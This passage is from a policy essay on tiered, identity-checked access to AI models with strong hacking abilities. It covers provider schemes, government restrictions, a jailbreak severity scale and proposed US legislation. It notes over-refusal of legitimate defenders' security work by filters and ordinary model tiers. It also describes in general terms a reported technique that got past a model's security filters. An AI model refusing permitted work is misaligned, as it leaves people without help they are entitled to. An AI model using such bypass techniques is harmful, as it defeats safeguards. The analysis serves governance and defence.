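3. The provider assesses the risk: what the hospital does, who else might get hold of its access, and how much harm they could do.
4. The provider sets an access level. It might unlock malware analysis for the hospital's five security staff and leave everyone else there on the ordinary version.
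5. The provider monitors use and looks for requests that don't fit, such as an attempt to scan another company's network.
6. If it finds serious misuse, the provider closes the account and tells the authorities.

Verification only establishes a customer's name. Assessing the customer's risk requires the most judgement, and a mistake at that step can lead to the wrong level of access. Reporting is the least settled step. American banks must by law report suspicious transactions, whereas Anthropic has only promised to notify the government when it finds significant patterns of misuse. Anthropic has some incentive to keep that promise because Commerce can reimpose its licence requirement.

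### Checks on who rents computing power

The first detailed plans for KYC in AI concerned companies that rent out computing power. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that these companies keep records on customers who rent enough to train a frontier model, and report high-risk ones to the US government. The scheme would exempt smaller customers by setting a threshold, which officials would adjust over time. Egan and Heim argued that renting allows more precise control than selling chips, because the provider can limit how much computing power a customer uses and cut off access at any time.

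In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule with some of the same features. American cloud companies would have had to verify their foreign customers' identities and report any who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Commerce could also have restricted accounts held by particular foreigners or based in particular countries. The identity check had no threshold like Egan and Heim's, so it would have covered a small French firm that rented a single server for its website.

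Neither plan became law under President Biden. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement on his first day back in office. BIS's chip rule of November 2026 revives part of the idea, since a licence can now depend on who rents a data centre's chips.

Both plans were designed mainly to identify customers who train models. An attacker who only uses a model needs little computing power, so AI companies have based their own checks on what a customer wants the model to do.

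### One model at several levels

A provider can sell the same model at several levels of access, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because many of the restrictions are separate from the weights. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the November 2026 models Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also share the same underlying model. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, so the filters barely affect researchers in most fields.

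OpenAI also trains separate versions to refuse less. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares how three access levels handle the same work. When a user requested a working demonstration of a published flaw, the ordinary GPT-5.5 declined and offered safer help, such as a tool that checks for vulnerable versions. The level for verified defenders wrote the demonstration but would not use it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber prepared that attack and tried it on a test machine. OpenAI intended this version to refuse less than GPT-5.5, not to be much more capable.

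If a provider wrongly refuses a user a higher tier, the user still has the ordinary version and loses only what the higher tier adds. The provider can therefore justify stricter checks for that tier than it could if refusal meant no access at all.

Some users can also receive the results of a model's work without being able to instruct it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced in August that business customers could have Mythos 5 scan code they own. They receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes, and a person must approve each fix. Other companies' security products can run Mythos in the background in the same way. The Lyon hospital could learn where its records system is weak, while an attacker who got into its account could not ask Mythos to write an attack. The attacker could still read the list of flaws, so this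 lowers the risk but does not remove it.

### Sorting requests instead of people

Fable's main filters are smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that examine requests and answers. Anthropic sets them to allow clearly harmless security requests. They block harmful requests, such as one to build a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as one to find vulnerabilities, which might as easily come from a defender as an attacker. As a safety margin, they also block some requests that are probably harmless, and Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

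Such a filter treats the programmer in Lyon and the attacker in Ohio alike if they ask for the same thing, which is fairer than the June order but no better at telling them apart. The bank's security tester suffers most. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models in August. Tiers can relax the filter for the tester while leaving it in place for everyone else.

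Anthropic says the filter it added before Fable 5's return blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. This is a good result against one known method, but it doesn't show how well the filter would work against methods nobody has reported yet.

Anthropic did not publish how many harmless coding requests this filter also flags, so outsiders cannot compare these errors with the 99%. Some of these errors were probably unavoidable, because programmers routinely ask models to fix code, as Amazon's researchers did.

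When the filter stops a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Opus 4.8 was one of the models that matched Fable's results in Amazon's report, so the hospital programmer may lose little when the filter stops her by mistake. The filter also took little away from attackers. It mattered more as a precaution against someone extending the technique and as a way to settle the dispute with Commerce.

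### Project Glasswing and Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic began by giving organisations it had chosen access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, which started in April 2026. The named launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations got access. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more, based in over 15 countries and working in fields such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access.

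Anthropic chose partners largely by how much depends on their software. It estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The Lyon hospital would not qualify by that standard, although the company that makes its records system might. This was a sensible way to choose partners for a model that few organisations could use, because one repair by a large supplier protects all its customers. But Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations to need the most advanced tools, which is too many to choose by hand.

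Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers of access, for which the company has taken applications since October. Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis and checking whether a flaw is real. Red Team Access adds authorised penetration testing and writing attack code. Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids, flight software and interbank transfers. No tier permits extortion, physical damage or mass destruction of data. The biology filters still apply to approved users, and biologists have a separate programme.

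The hospital programmer can review and patch her own code without Defense Access. She would need it to confirm that a flaw can be exploited, and Anthropic aims to decide such applications in two days. Individual applicants show photo identification, describe their security work, and may have to take a live selfie. They do not have to prove a track record, so the newcomer to open-source security can join.

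The bank's tester needs Red Team Access, for which only organisations can apply. Her firm might show a recognised testing accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw. A small firm without either can still apply if it meets four conditions:

- it registered as a business at least a year ago;
- it has public information about its testing services;
- at least two of its testers hold certificates in offensive security;
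- it can show a test report, contract or client reference from the past 12 months.

The firm then needs separate approval to use the model for clients. An in-house team has to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. BIS's exception for cybersecurity exports is also based on permission, but here the provider checks for it before unlocking anything.

### OpenAI's programmes

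From the start, OpenAI let any customer apply for access, while Anthropic mostly chose its partners. OpenAI launched its scheme in February with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), and in April it added higher tiers, the top one offering a special model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which only about 40 organisations had access to at the time. With its October tiers, Anthropic has moved towards OpenAI's method.

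In August OpenAI reorganised the scheme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. With Blue, several general models refuse defensive work less often. Red does the same for the newest models and gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* describes as trained specially for security tasks. Individuals can apply only for Blue. According to OpenAI, approval depends on identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen security more widely.

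| Tier | Who can apply | Main evidence | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Individuals and organisations | Proof of identity or business registration; description of the work | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations; up to 75 users | Accreditation, certificates or past reports; background checks on staff | Authorised break-in tests and writing attack code |
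| Anthropic, Specialized | Organisations; up to 25 users | Authority to test critical systems; review with the US government | The most dangerous techniques |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Proof of identity; description of the work | Fewer refusals on models such as GPT-6 Sol |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Case-by-case review | Fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra; GPT-5.6-Cyber |

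The access each tier gives changes with every model. A Blue member gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol but ordinary safeguards on the more recent GPT-6.2 Astra. Even Red members need an extra approval to use GPT-6 Cyber. A defender who has passed one check may therefore have to pass another to keep using the best model available. But OpenAI can widen access to older models as they become less dangerous relative to what anyone can download.

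### Trusted partners and the White House

The US government had begun to take part in these choices before it imposed the June control. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2 June 2026) directs agencies to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", meaning models whose hacking abilities exceed a classified threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. A developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, and then work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that receive the model early.

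Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) points out that the government's 30 days come before the release to partners, not the release to the public. The public therefore waits through the government's stage and then the partners' stage, and the order sets no limit on how long the partners' stage can last. The order also doesn't define a trusted partner or give criteria for choosing one beyond general aims. It tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities in the United States get such models where appropriate, so officials have a duty to help defenders get access as well as to deny it to dangerous users.

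OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was the first real trial of this approach. In late June, two White House offices asked the company to limit the model to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. The preview began on 26 June with 20 partners. Quartz (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI's executives could not explain the criteria. WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reports that the company sent the government a list and received feedback on it.

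After further tests by CAISI, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described this as a green light from the administration. A White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide for themselves when to release a model.

The official was right that the request was formally voluntary, and Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI also described its position as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. But the request came two weeks after Commerce had forced Fable 5 offline. The order's bar on compulsory licensing also provides only that the section on frontier models does not authorise such a requirement. It does not affect the export powers that Commerce used ten days later. A company that refused a request would therefore have had good reason to expect a letter from Commerce.

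Restricting a model before release does less harm than recalling it, because nobody has yet built a product on it. But the staged release was cruder than the companies' own tiers, because everyone outside the list had to wait, whatever their risk, and could not apply for access on known terms. OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from defenders, foreign partners and others.

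The administration completed the framework at the start of August. It showed the details to more than a dozen companies at a closed meeting on 4 August but did not publish them, according to the Chinese news report *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026). The framework covers only closed models, and no single department was in charge of it. Five Democratic senators asked for the standards that officials use to assess models. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology called the result soft compliance, in which a company cannot really refuse once the White House sees a security risk. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

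The government's role is clearest in the top tier of Anthropic's scheme, Specialized Access, where the company and the US government review every application together. Anthropic decides on Defense and Red Team Access itself. This division is reasonable because officials may know that a firm is a front for foreign intelligence, and only the top tier has few enough applicants for them to review each one. Applicants can read what evidence the tier requires, but they can't find out what would make the government object.

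### Privacy

People who apply for a tier give up some anonymity, and usually some secrecy about their work. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default. Security staff have a particular reason to dislike this, because their requests describe unrepaired flaws that someone who stole the records could exploit. Providers need the records to monitor how their models are used. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that OpenAI may limit access to its most permissive models where it keeps no data or where customers use them through another company's platform.

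Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards system runs automatic checks on records that stay in the customer's own cloud storage, which would reduce the danger of one large theft from the provider. In early December it was not yet generally available, although some organisations with an existing exemption could join the tiers without data retention. The system is for organisations, so it will not help a volunteer who works alone. She can avoid the identity check by staying on the ordinary model, which is a real choice as long as that model remains useful for her work.

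### Small and foreign users

Large companies can more easily produce accreditations and audit certificates. A freelance tester may be as honest and skilled as a firm's employee, yet she cannot get Red Team Access or Daybreak Red. Providers can reply that a freelancer has nobody to supervise her, and that she can still use the lower tiers. This is a fair reason to ask her for more evidence, but a weak reason to refuse to consider any. A bank that hired her could confirm the dates and targets of her test, and the provider could unlock the higher tier for that job only.

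Foreign users' access depends on where they live. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, from October, says that the company considers an applicant's legal environment, the risk of diversion, and whether someone could force the applicant to hand over access, and that it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve armed forces, intelligence agencies or police.

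An honest company may therefore lose access because its government can demand its passwords. That danger is real, though, and the test is better than the one in the June order because it treats location as one factor among several. The French hospital would probably pass. Americans still have an advantage in the top tier, where their own government takes part in the review. Users whom neither company will approve may still benefit when their software suppliers have access, and Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source projects.

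### Favouritism

AI companies now influence which security firms succeed. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A firm with the model may find flaws that its competitors miss. The providers also have products to sell, and Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, was a Glasswing launch partner. Anthropic may still have chosen well, since an attack on Amazon's cloud service would affect a very large number of people, but outsiders had no published criteria for checking its choices.

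The present schemes are better on this point. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public register. OpenAI's rules say that a purchase or contract does not guarantee access. But both companies keep wide discretion, and OpenAI's question about who can strengthen security more widely will tend to favour applicants who are already prominent. Government approval offers little protection against favouritism while officials keep their criteria secret.

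### False identities and mistaken refusals

OpenAI says in its application form that its checks will not prevent all misuse. An attacker can apply with a stolen passport, bribe an employee of an approved firm, or steal an approved customer's login. The higher tiers make each of these methods harder. Individual members of OpenAI's scheme now need a physical security key to log in, so a stolen password is no longer enough. Anthropic limits how long passwords for software remain valid. Checks on the devices and backgrounds of Red Team staff make a fake firm more expensive to set up.

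These measures do little against a dishonest employee with her own key. The limits of 75 and 25 users reduce the number of people who could misuse a grant, and monitoring may catch someone who does. An attacker with a stolen identity is most likely to succeed at the lowest tier, where there is the least to gain.

Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes a government ID check for individual applicants. Such checks also go wrong for honest people. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification, removed access from the individual accounts affected, and apologised. Those users had to apply again with no guarantee of approval. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a member since April describes moving to a new account, passing the identity check and then being refused.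 OpenAI's support staff cannot overrule a decision or explain the checks behind it. One complaint doesn't show how often this happens, and neither company publishes its rate of mistaken refusals.

### The cost of checking

Identity checks are cheap, but paying staff to review applications costs more. If 300,000 organisations applied and each review took four hours (an invented figure), the reviews would occupy more than 600 people for a year. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks, but said in early December that high demand was slowing its decisions. Automatic checks at the lowest tier free reviewers to assess the applicants who could do the most harm.

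Tiered access also places burdens on customers. From 15 December, a hospital with Defense Access will no longer be able to connect its software to Claude with long-lived passwords, and may have to rebuild part of its login system. This change would be good practice even without an AI model, but a hospital with one programmer may not manage it soon. Under OpenAI's terms, a business customer that breaks the programme's rules must cover OpenAI's resulting liabilities to others, and the usual limits on what the customer might owe do not apply. A bank can insure itself against that risk more easily than a two-person testing firm, which may decide to keep using the ordinary model.

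## Graduated remedies and fair procedure

Access tiers set in advance what each customer may do with a model. When someone reports a flaw in a model already in use, officials also have to decide how much to restrict while they find out how serious the flaw is. In June, Commerce went in about a day from no restriction to requiring a licence for every foreign person. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, proposes four steps for such cases in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026).

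### From a patch to an emergency order

Suppose a researcher reports a way of wording requests that gets past a hosted model's filters on security work. The table shows Rasser's steps applied to this hypothetical finding, which becomes more serious at each step. Rasser proposes the remedies, and the last two columns show how they would probably affect two low-risk users.

| What reviewers find | Remedy | Hospital programmer in Lyon | Bank's security tester |
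|---|---|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak: it reveals one flaw that is already public | Patch and monitoring | Keeps the model, with a few more mistaken refusals | Keeps the model, with more mistaken refusals |
| Moderate help to attackers: it works on several kinds of flaw | Conditional deployment, narrower access, more logging | Has to prove her identity before she can ask about security | Keeps her access, but the provider stores more about her clients' systems |
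| A high-risk ability behind weak safeguards: the model writes new, working attacks | Temporary restrictions, controlled access, a required fix | Falls back on an older model unless the hospital has approval | Keeps the model if her firm has approval |
| An acute threat to national security: a hostile agency is already using the technique | Emergency order, classified review, escalation to other departments | Probably loses the model | Probably loses the model |

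The third step works only if the provider already knows its customers well enough to avoid another shutdown for everyone.

A new government agency would have 72 hours to review a claim of an acute threat before imposing a temporary order. The agency would then need independent validation and would have to issue a written determination within 30 days. The government would carry the burden of proof throughout, and an order would lapse if officials missed a deadline.

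Developers test their own models for months, but Rasser argues that 72 hours is enough for the agency because it would only be checking one specific claim against results it already had from a 30-day review before release. In June, three days would have been enough to try Amazon's technique on other models. But the model would presumably stay online during the check, which is a serious drawback if the flaw is grave.

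The 30-day deadline would not have brought Fable 5 back sooner, because the June control lasted only 18 days. The ladder would have helped mainly by giving officials a lower step to choose, and on the public evidence, Amazon's finding warranted only the first step.

### Grading a jailbreak

Officials and developers need some agreed way to tell a narrow jailbreak from a dangerous one. After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale with five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four questions:

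- How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools already available?
- How many kinds of target or task does it work on?
- How little effort and skill does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- How easily could an attacker find or obtain it?

The sum of the scores gives a provisional level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They can raise it, for example, if the developer has no quick fix or if the model has revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software. If the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing new, scoring stops at level 0.

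Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw just before then would have scored high because no other tool could find it, but the same result would score zero today because every scanner detects it.

By Anthropic's account, eight other models produced the same demonstration, so Amazon's finding would also score at or near zero. The same reasoning lies behind *H* in the earlier formula. The score therefore depends heavily on which tools reviewers compare the model with. An official who doubted that the other models were equivalent, or who expected attackers to extend the technique, would give a higher score. The fourth question also has a weakness, because a technique that a trusted researcher keeps confidential can score zero on it even though someone else may discover it the following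 week.

Anthropic has an interest in low scores because they keep its products on sale. The rule against lowering a level offers some protection, but a lenient reviewer could give low scores from the start. Rasser doesn't discuss the scale, but he rejects treating Anthropic's claims about its fixes as "presumptively correct". He objects just as strongly to officials acting on Amazon's claims without independent validation.

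Some critics distrust Anthropic's motives more generally. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, an essay written soon after the order, quotes David Sacks's accusation that the company is pursuing "regulatory capture", or rules that favour it. If officials adopted a severity scale, it would also apply to Anthropic's competitors.

Developers may still have to write the first drafts, because they see the most jailbreaks. Anthropic has asked for critiques of its draft and invited outside researchers to submit jailbreaks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the main requirements in OpenAI's plan for federal rules rely on evaluation methods that do not yet exist. Letting a developer score its own model is more dangerous than letting it write the first draft, and an independent tester could do the scoring instead.

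### A letter, a temporary listing or a statute

Commerce could keep sending letters to individual companies. These letters are quick, but they are confidential, so other developers don't learn what would lead Commerce to send them one.

Mayer Brown suggests a published control instead. BIS could place models above some technical threshold in 0Y521, a temporary category on the Commerce Control List for items it wants to control before it settles on a permanent entry. BIS used this category in 2020 for software that trains neural networks to analyse satellite images. An entry normally lasts a year unless BIS extends it, which suits a technology whose substitutes improve quickly.

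With a published threshold, every developer would know whether its model was covered, and BIS could not easily single out one company. The hospital would gain little unless BIS added exceptions for low-risk users, because a 0Y521 entry normally requires a licence for every destination except Canada. A listing would also not settle whether giving someone access to a hosted model is an export.

Congress could settle that question with a new statute. Rasser argues that Congress should create both an agency to evaluate models and a narrow emergency power to act on the findings, because an agency without that power would again have to use export rules poorly suited to the task. The most detailed bill so far is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July with support from both parties.

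Section 8 of the bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could limit an order to particular people, purposes or means of access, and could make it depend on whether certain safeguards were in place. For instance, an order could stop unverified accounts from using a model for security work without restricting verified hospitals. Each order would have to state what would end it and describe any fix the developer could make.

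The Secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first. If the danger were too urgent for that, the Secretary would have to explain why in writing. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on a new finding, based on the facts at that time.

The power is meant for catastrophic risks. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable, material risk that a model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Help with a cyberweapon counts only if that help is not otherwise publicly available. Amazon's finding, as Anthropic described it, would fall far short of this threshold, as would most attacks on a single hospital. The bill therefore provides something like the strongest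 remedies on Rasser's ladder but few of the milder ones.

*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a July post from the Canary Institute, welcomes the bill but finds gaps in it. Only the independent auditors of the largest developers, roughly five companies, would have to refer an imminent danger to the Secretary. The Secretary would not have to act on the referral. The officials who receive incident reports would have no power to demand documents.

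The bill would also make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would probably block a repeat of the June order if officials gave catastrophe as the reason. But Commerce based that order partly on the danger from foreign military intelligence, which it could argue is a different ground.

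Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran announced a rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, on the same day. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) describes a graduated response, from slowing a system down to shutting it off. The Secretary of Homeland Security would give the orders, and developers would have to keep the technical ability to carry them out. Lieu's office cites the June shutdown as a reason for the bill. *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* (Tom's Hardware) notes that the bill's definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Amazon's researchers were testing Fable 5, so their finding might not have counted as an incident.

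Other proposals focus on evaluation. The Great American AI Act, a June draft that grew into the FRONTIER Act, would have CAISI oversee independent auditors, according to LawAI. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes an earlier bill that would have the Department of Energy test models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Congress has passed none of these, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

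### What a court could review

Under ordinary American administrative law, a court can set aside a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", for example because officials ignored important evidence or gave no reasoned explanation. Section 4821 of the 2018 Act exempts most export control decisions from this kind of review. A company that receives a letter therefore can't rely on such review to argue that Commerce failed to compare its model with others, or that a deadline to fix the flaw would have been enough.

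Apart from constitutional claims, a company can argue only that officials plainly exceeded their powers, and courts apply a demanding standard to that argument. In its lawsuit, Legion relied partly on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorisation from Congress before officials decide matters of vast economic or political importance. Rasser notes that this doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's February 2026 decision striking down the administration's emergency tariffs.

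If Legion had continued, a judge could have decided whether access is an export, but probably not whether an 18-day shutdown was necessary. Under present law, courts therefore mostly cannot review two questions in the proportionality test, namely whether a milder measure would have been enough and whether the benefit justified the burden.

The FRONTIER Act would bring back the "arbitrary and capricious" standard, but only for final orders. Until a final order followed, courts could review a provisional order only on a claim that the power itself was unconstitutional. If the Secretary let a provisional order lapse after 45 days, a court might never examine the evidence. The June control lasted well under 45 days.

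The developer could ask for a hearing within the department. The Secretary would have to hand over the information behind the order, show that adequate evidence supported it and decide within 30 days of the request. This is far more than Anthropic got in June, although the Secretary could choose the hearing officer and would make the final decision. Legion and the Lyon hospital could not ask for a hearing themselves, so they would have to rely on Anthropic to argue their case.

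### Whether weights are speech

Free-speech law may also limit export controls. American courts are especially suspicious of a "prior restraint", a rule that makes people get official permission before they speak. In the 1990s a graduate student, Daniel Bernstein, argued that export licensing of his encryption code was such a restraint. A federal appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case and never issued a final one. Another appeals court held in 2000 that source code is protected speech.

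Model weights are harder to classify. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that people use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights mainly work as instructions for machines. An article in Lawfare argues, by contrast, that language models have a clear claim to count as "pure speech" because developers build them out of human expression. Restrictions on the models would then face the strictest constitutional test.

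Rozenshtein has the stronger argument about the weights file, since nobody can read billions of numbers as a message. But an outright ban on publishing weights would also stop researchers from sharing their work, which looks more like speech. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) also think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, yet they regard restrictions on open releases or hosted access as a form of prior restraint. In *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) concludes that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

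For hosted access, the First Amendment question is whether the model's answers are protected. *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) argues that they are, because Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and because AI companies make expressive choices when they select training data and set a model's limits. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* replies that a model's opinion about the best Beatle is hardly a message from one human to another, since everyone at the company may disagree with it. The article accepts that some AI laws could be unconstitutional. Even if Barthold is right, the right to receive information that he describes belongs to Americans, so it would not help the programmer in Lyon. A challenge would have to rest on the rights of Anthropic or of an American customer.

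Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that lawmakers should include First Amendment protections in any system for licensing them without waiting for an answer. This makes practical sense. If a court later decided that weights were speech, it might strike down a licensing system that lacked these protections, perhaps in the middle of an emergency. If it decided that they were not, the protections would still have guarded developers against arbitrary refusals.

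The Supreme Court described such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The censor had to decide quickly and, to stop a film, had to go to court and prove that the law did not protect it. The court then had to rule promptly. Rasser's plan comes fairly close to this standard because it sets deadlines and puts the burden of proof on the government. The FRONTIER Act's 45 days without ordinary court review would be hard to defend if a judge treated access to a model as speech.

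### Speed, capture and abuse

Officials sometimes have good reasons to act quickly and secretly. Attackers can learn how to use a jailbreak from a public description of it, and disclosing who is using it may expose an intelligence source. If Amazon's finding had been as grave as Sacks said, even three days of review might have been too long. These reasons support letting officials act first and explain later, as the FRONTIER Act does, but they are poor reasons to withhold the technical details from Anthropic, the only company that could fix the model.

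The bill may require too much disclosure. Its hearing provision requires the Secretary to give the developer everything the order relied on, and that provision has no exception for classified intelligence. Officials who wanted to protect a source might look for another legal power.

Opponents of a permanent licensing body worry that it would delay useful models and come under the influence of the companies it regulates. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* opposes such licensing but argues that unexplained orders like the one in June are worse. It predicts that these orders will make companies hold back new models, and it too calls for Congress to write clear standards.

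Rasser says the 30-day review would add little delay because it would run largely alongside the testing developers already do. That is plausible for a large company with a long testing period, but less so for a small one. He also argues that a statutory agency would carry "strictly less" risk of capture than a system in which a chief executive can set off a shutdown by calling a cabinet secretary. This claim is too strong, because a captured agency could favour a rival with every new model, while an improvised order can do so once.

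His safeguards against capture include several competing evaluators, published findings, public funding instead of industry fees, and fixed, staggered terms for the agency's leaders. The fixed terms may now have little effect because, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, the Supreme Court decided in June to end the legal protections that kept presidents from dismissing agency officials. The FRONTIER Act would give the new official in charge even less independence, since the Commerce Secretary would appoint that person without a fixed term or Senate confirmation.

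Funding is another difficulty. Rasser puts CAISI's staff at roughly 30 and its total funding since 2024 at about $30 million, and cites an estimate that a properly equipped centre would need $84 million a year. An agency without enough staff to check claims itself would have to depend on the developers' own tests.

A government could also use any of these powers to punish a company it dislikes. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* describes a suspicion that senior officials pick favourites for personal and political reasons. It also cites a presidential memorandum, issued a week before the June order, which says that no company should be able to disable an AI system that American national security staff depend on. The order then made Anthropic cut off allied governments in the same way.

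Milder steps may make abuse easier to hide. A worldwide shutdown makes news, but if officials privately ask a company to narrow access to its models, it may comply without the public finding out. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, already calls the administration's unpublished framework a "de facto" licensing system and asks whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If officials published their findings at every step, outsiders could check whether they treat rival companies alike. The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to publish final orders but not provisional ones, so if a provisional order lapsed after 45 days, only the company and the congressional committees that receive a copy might know about it.
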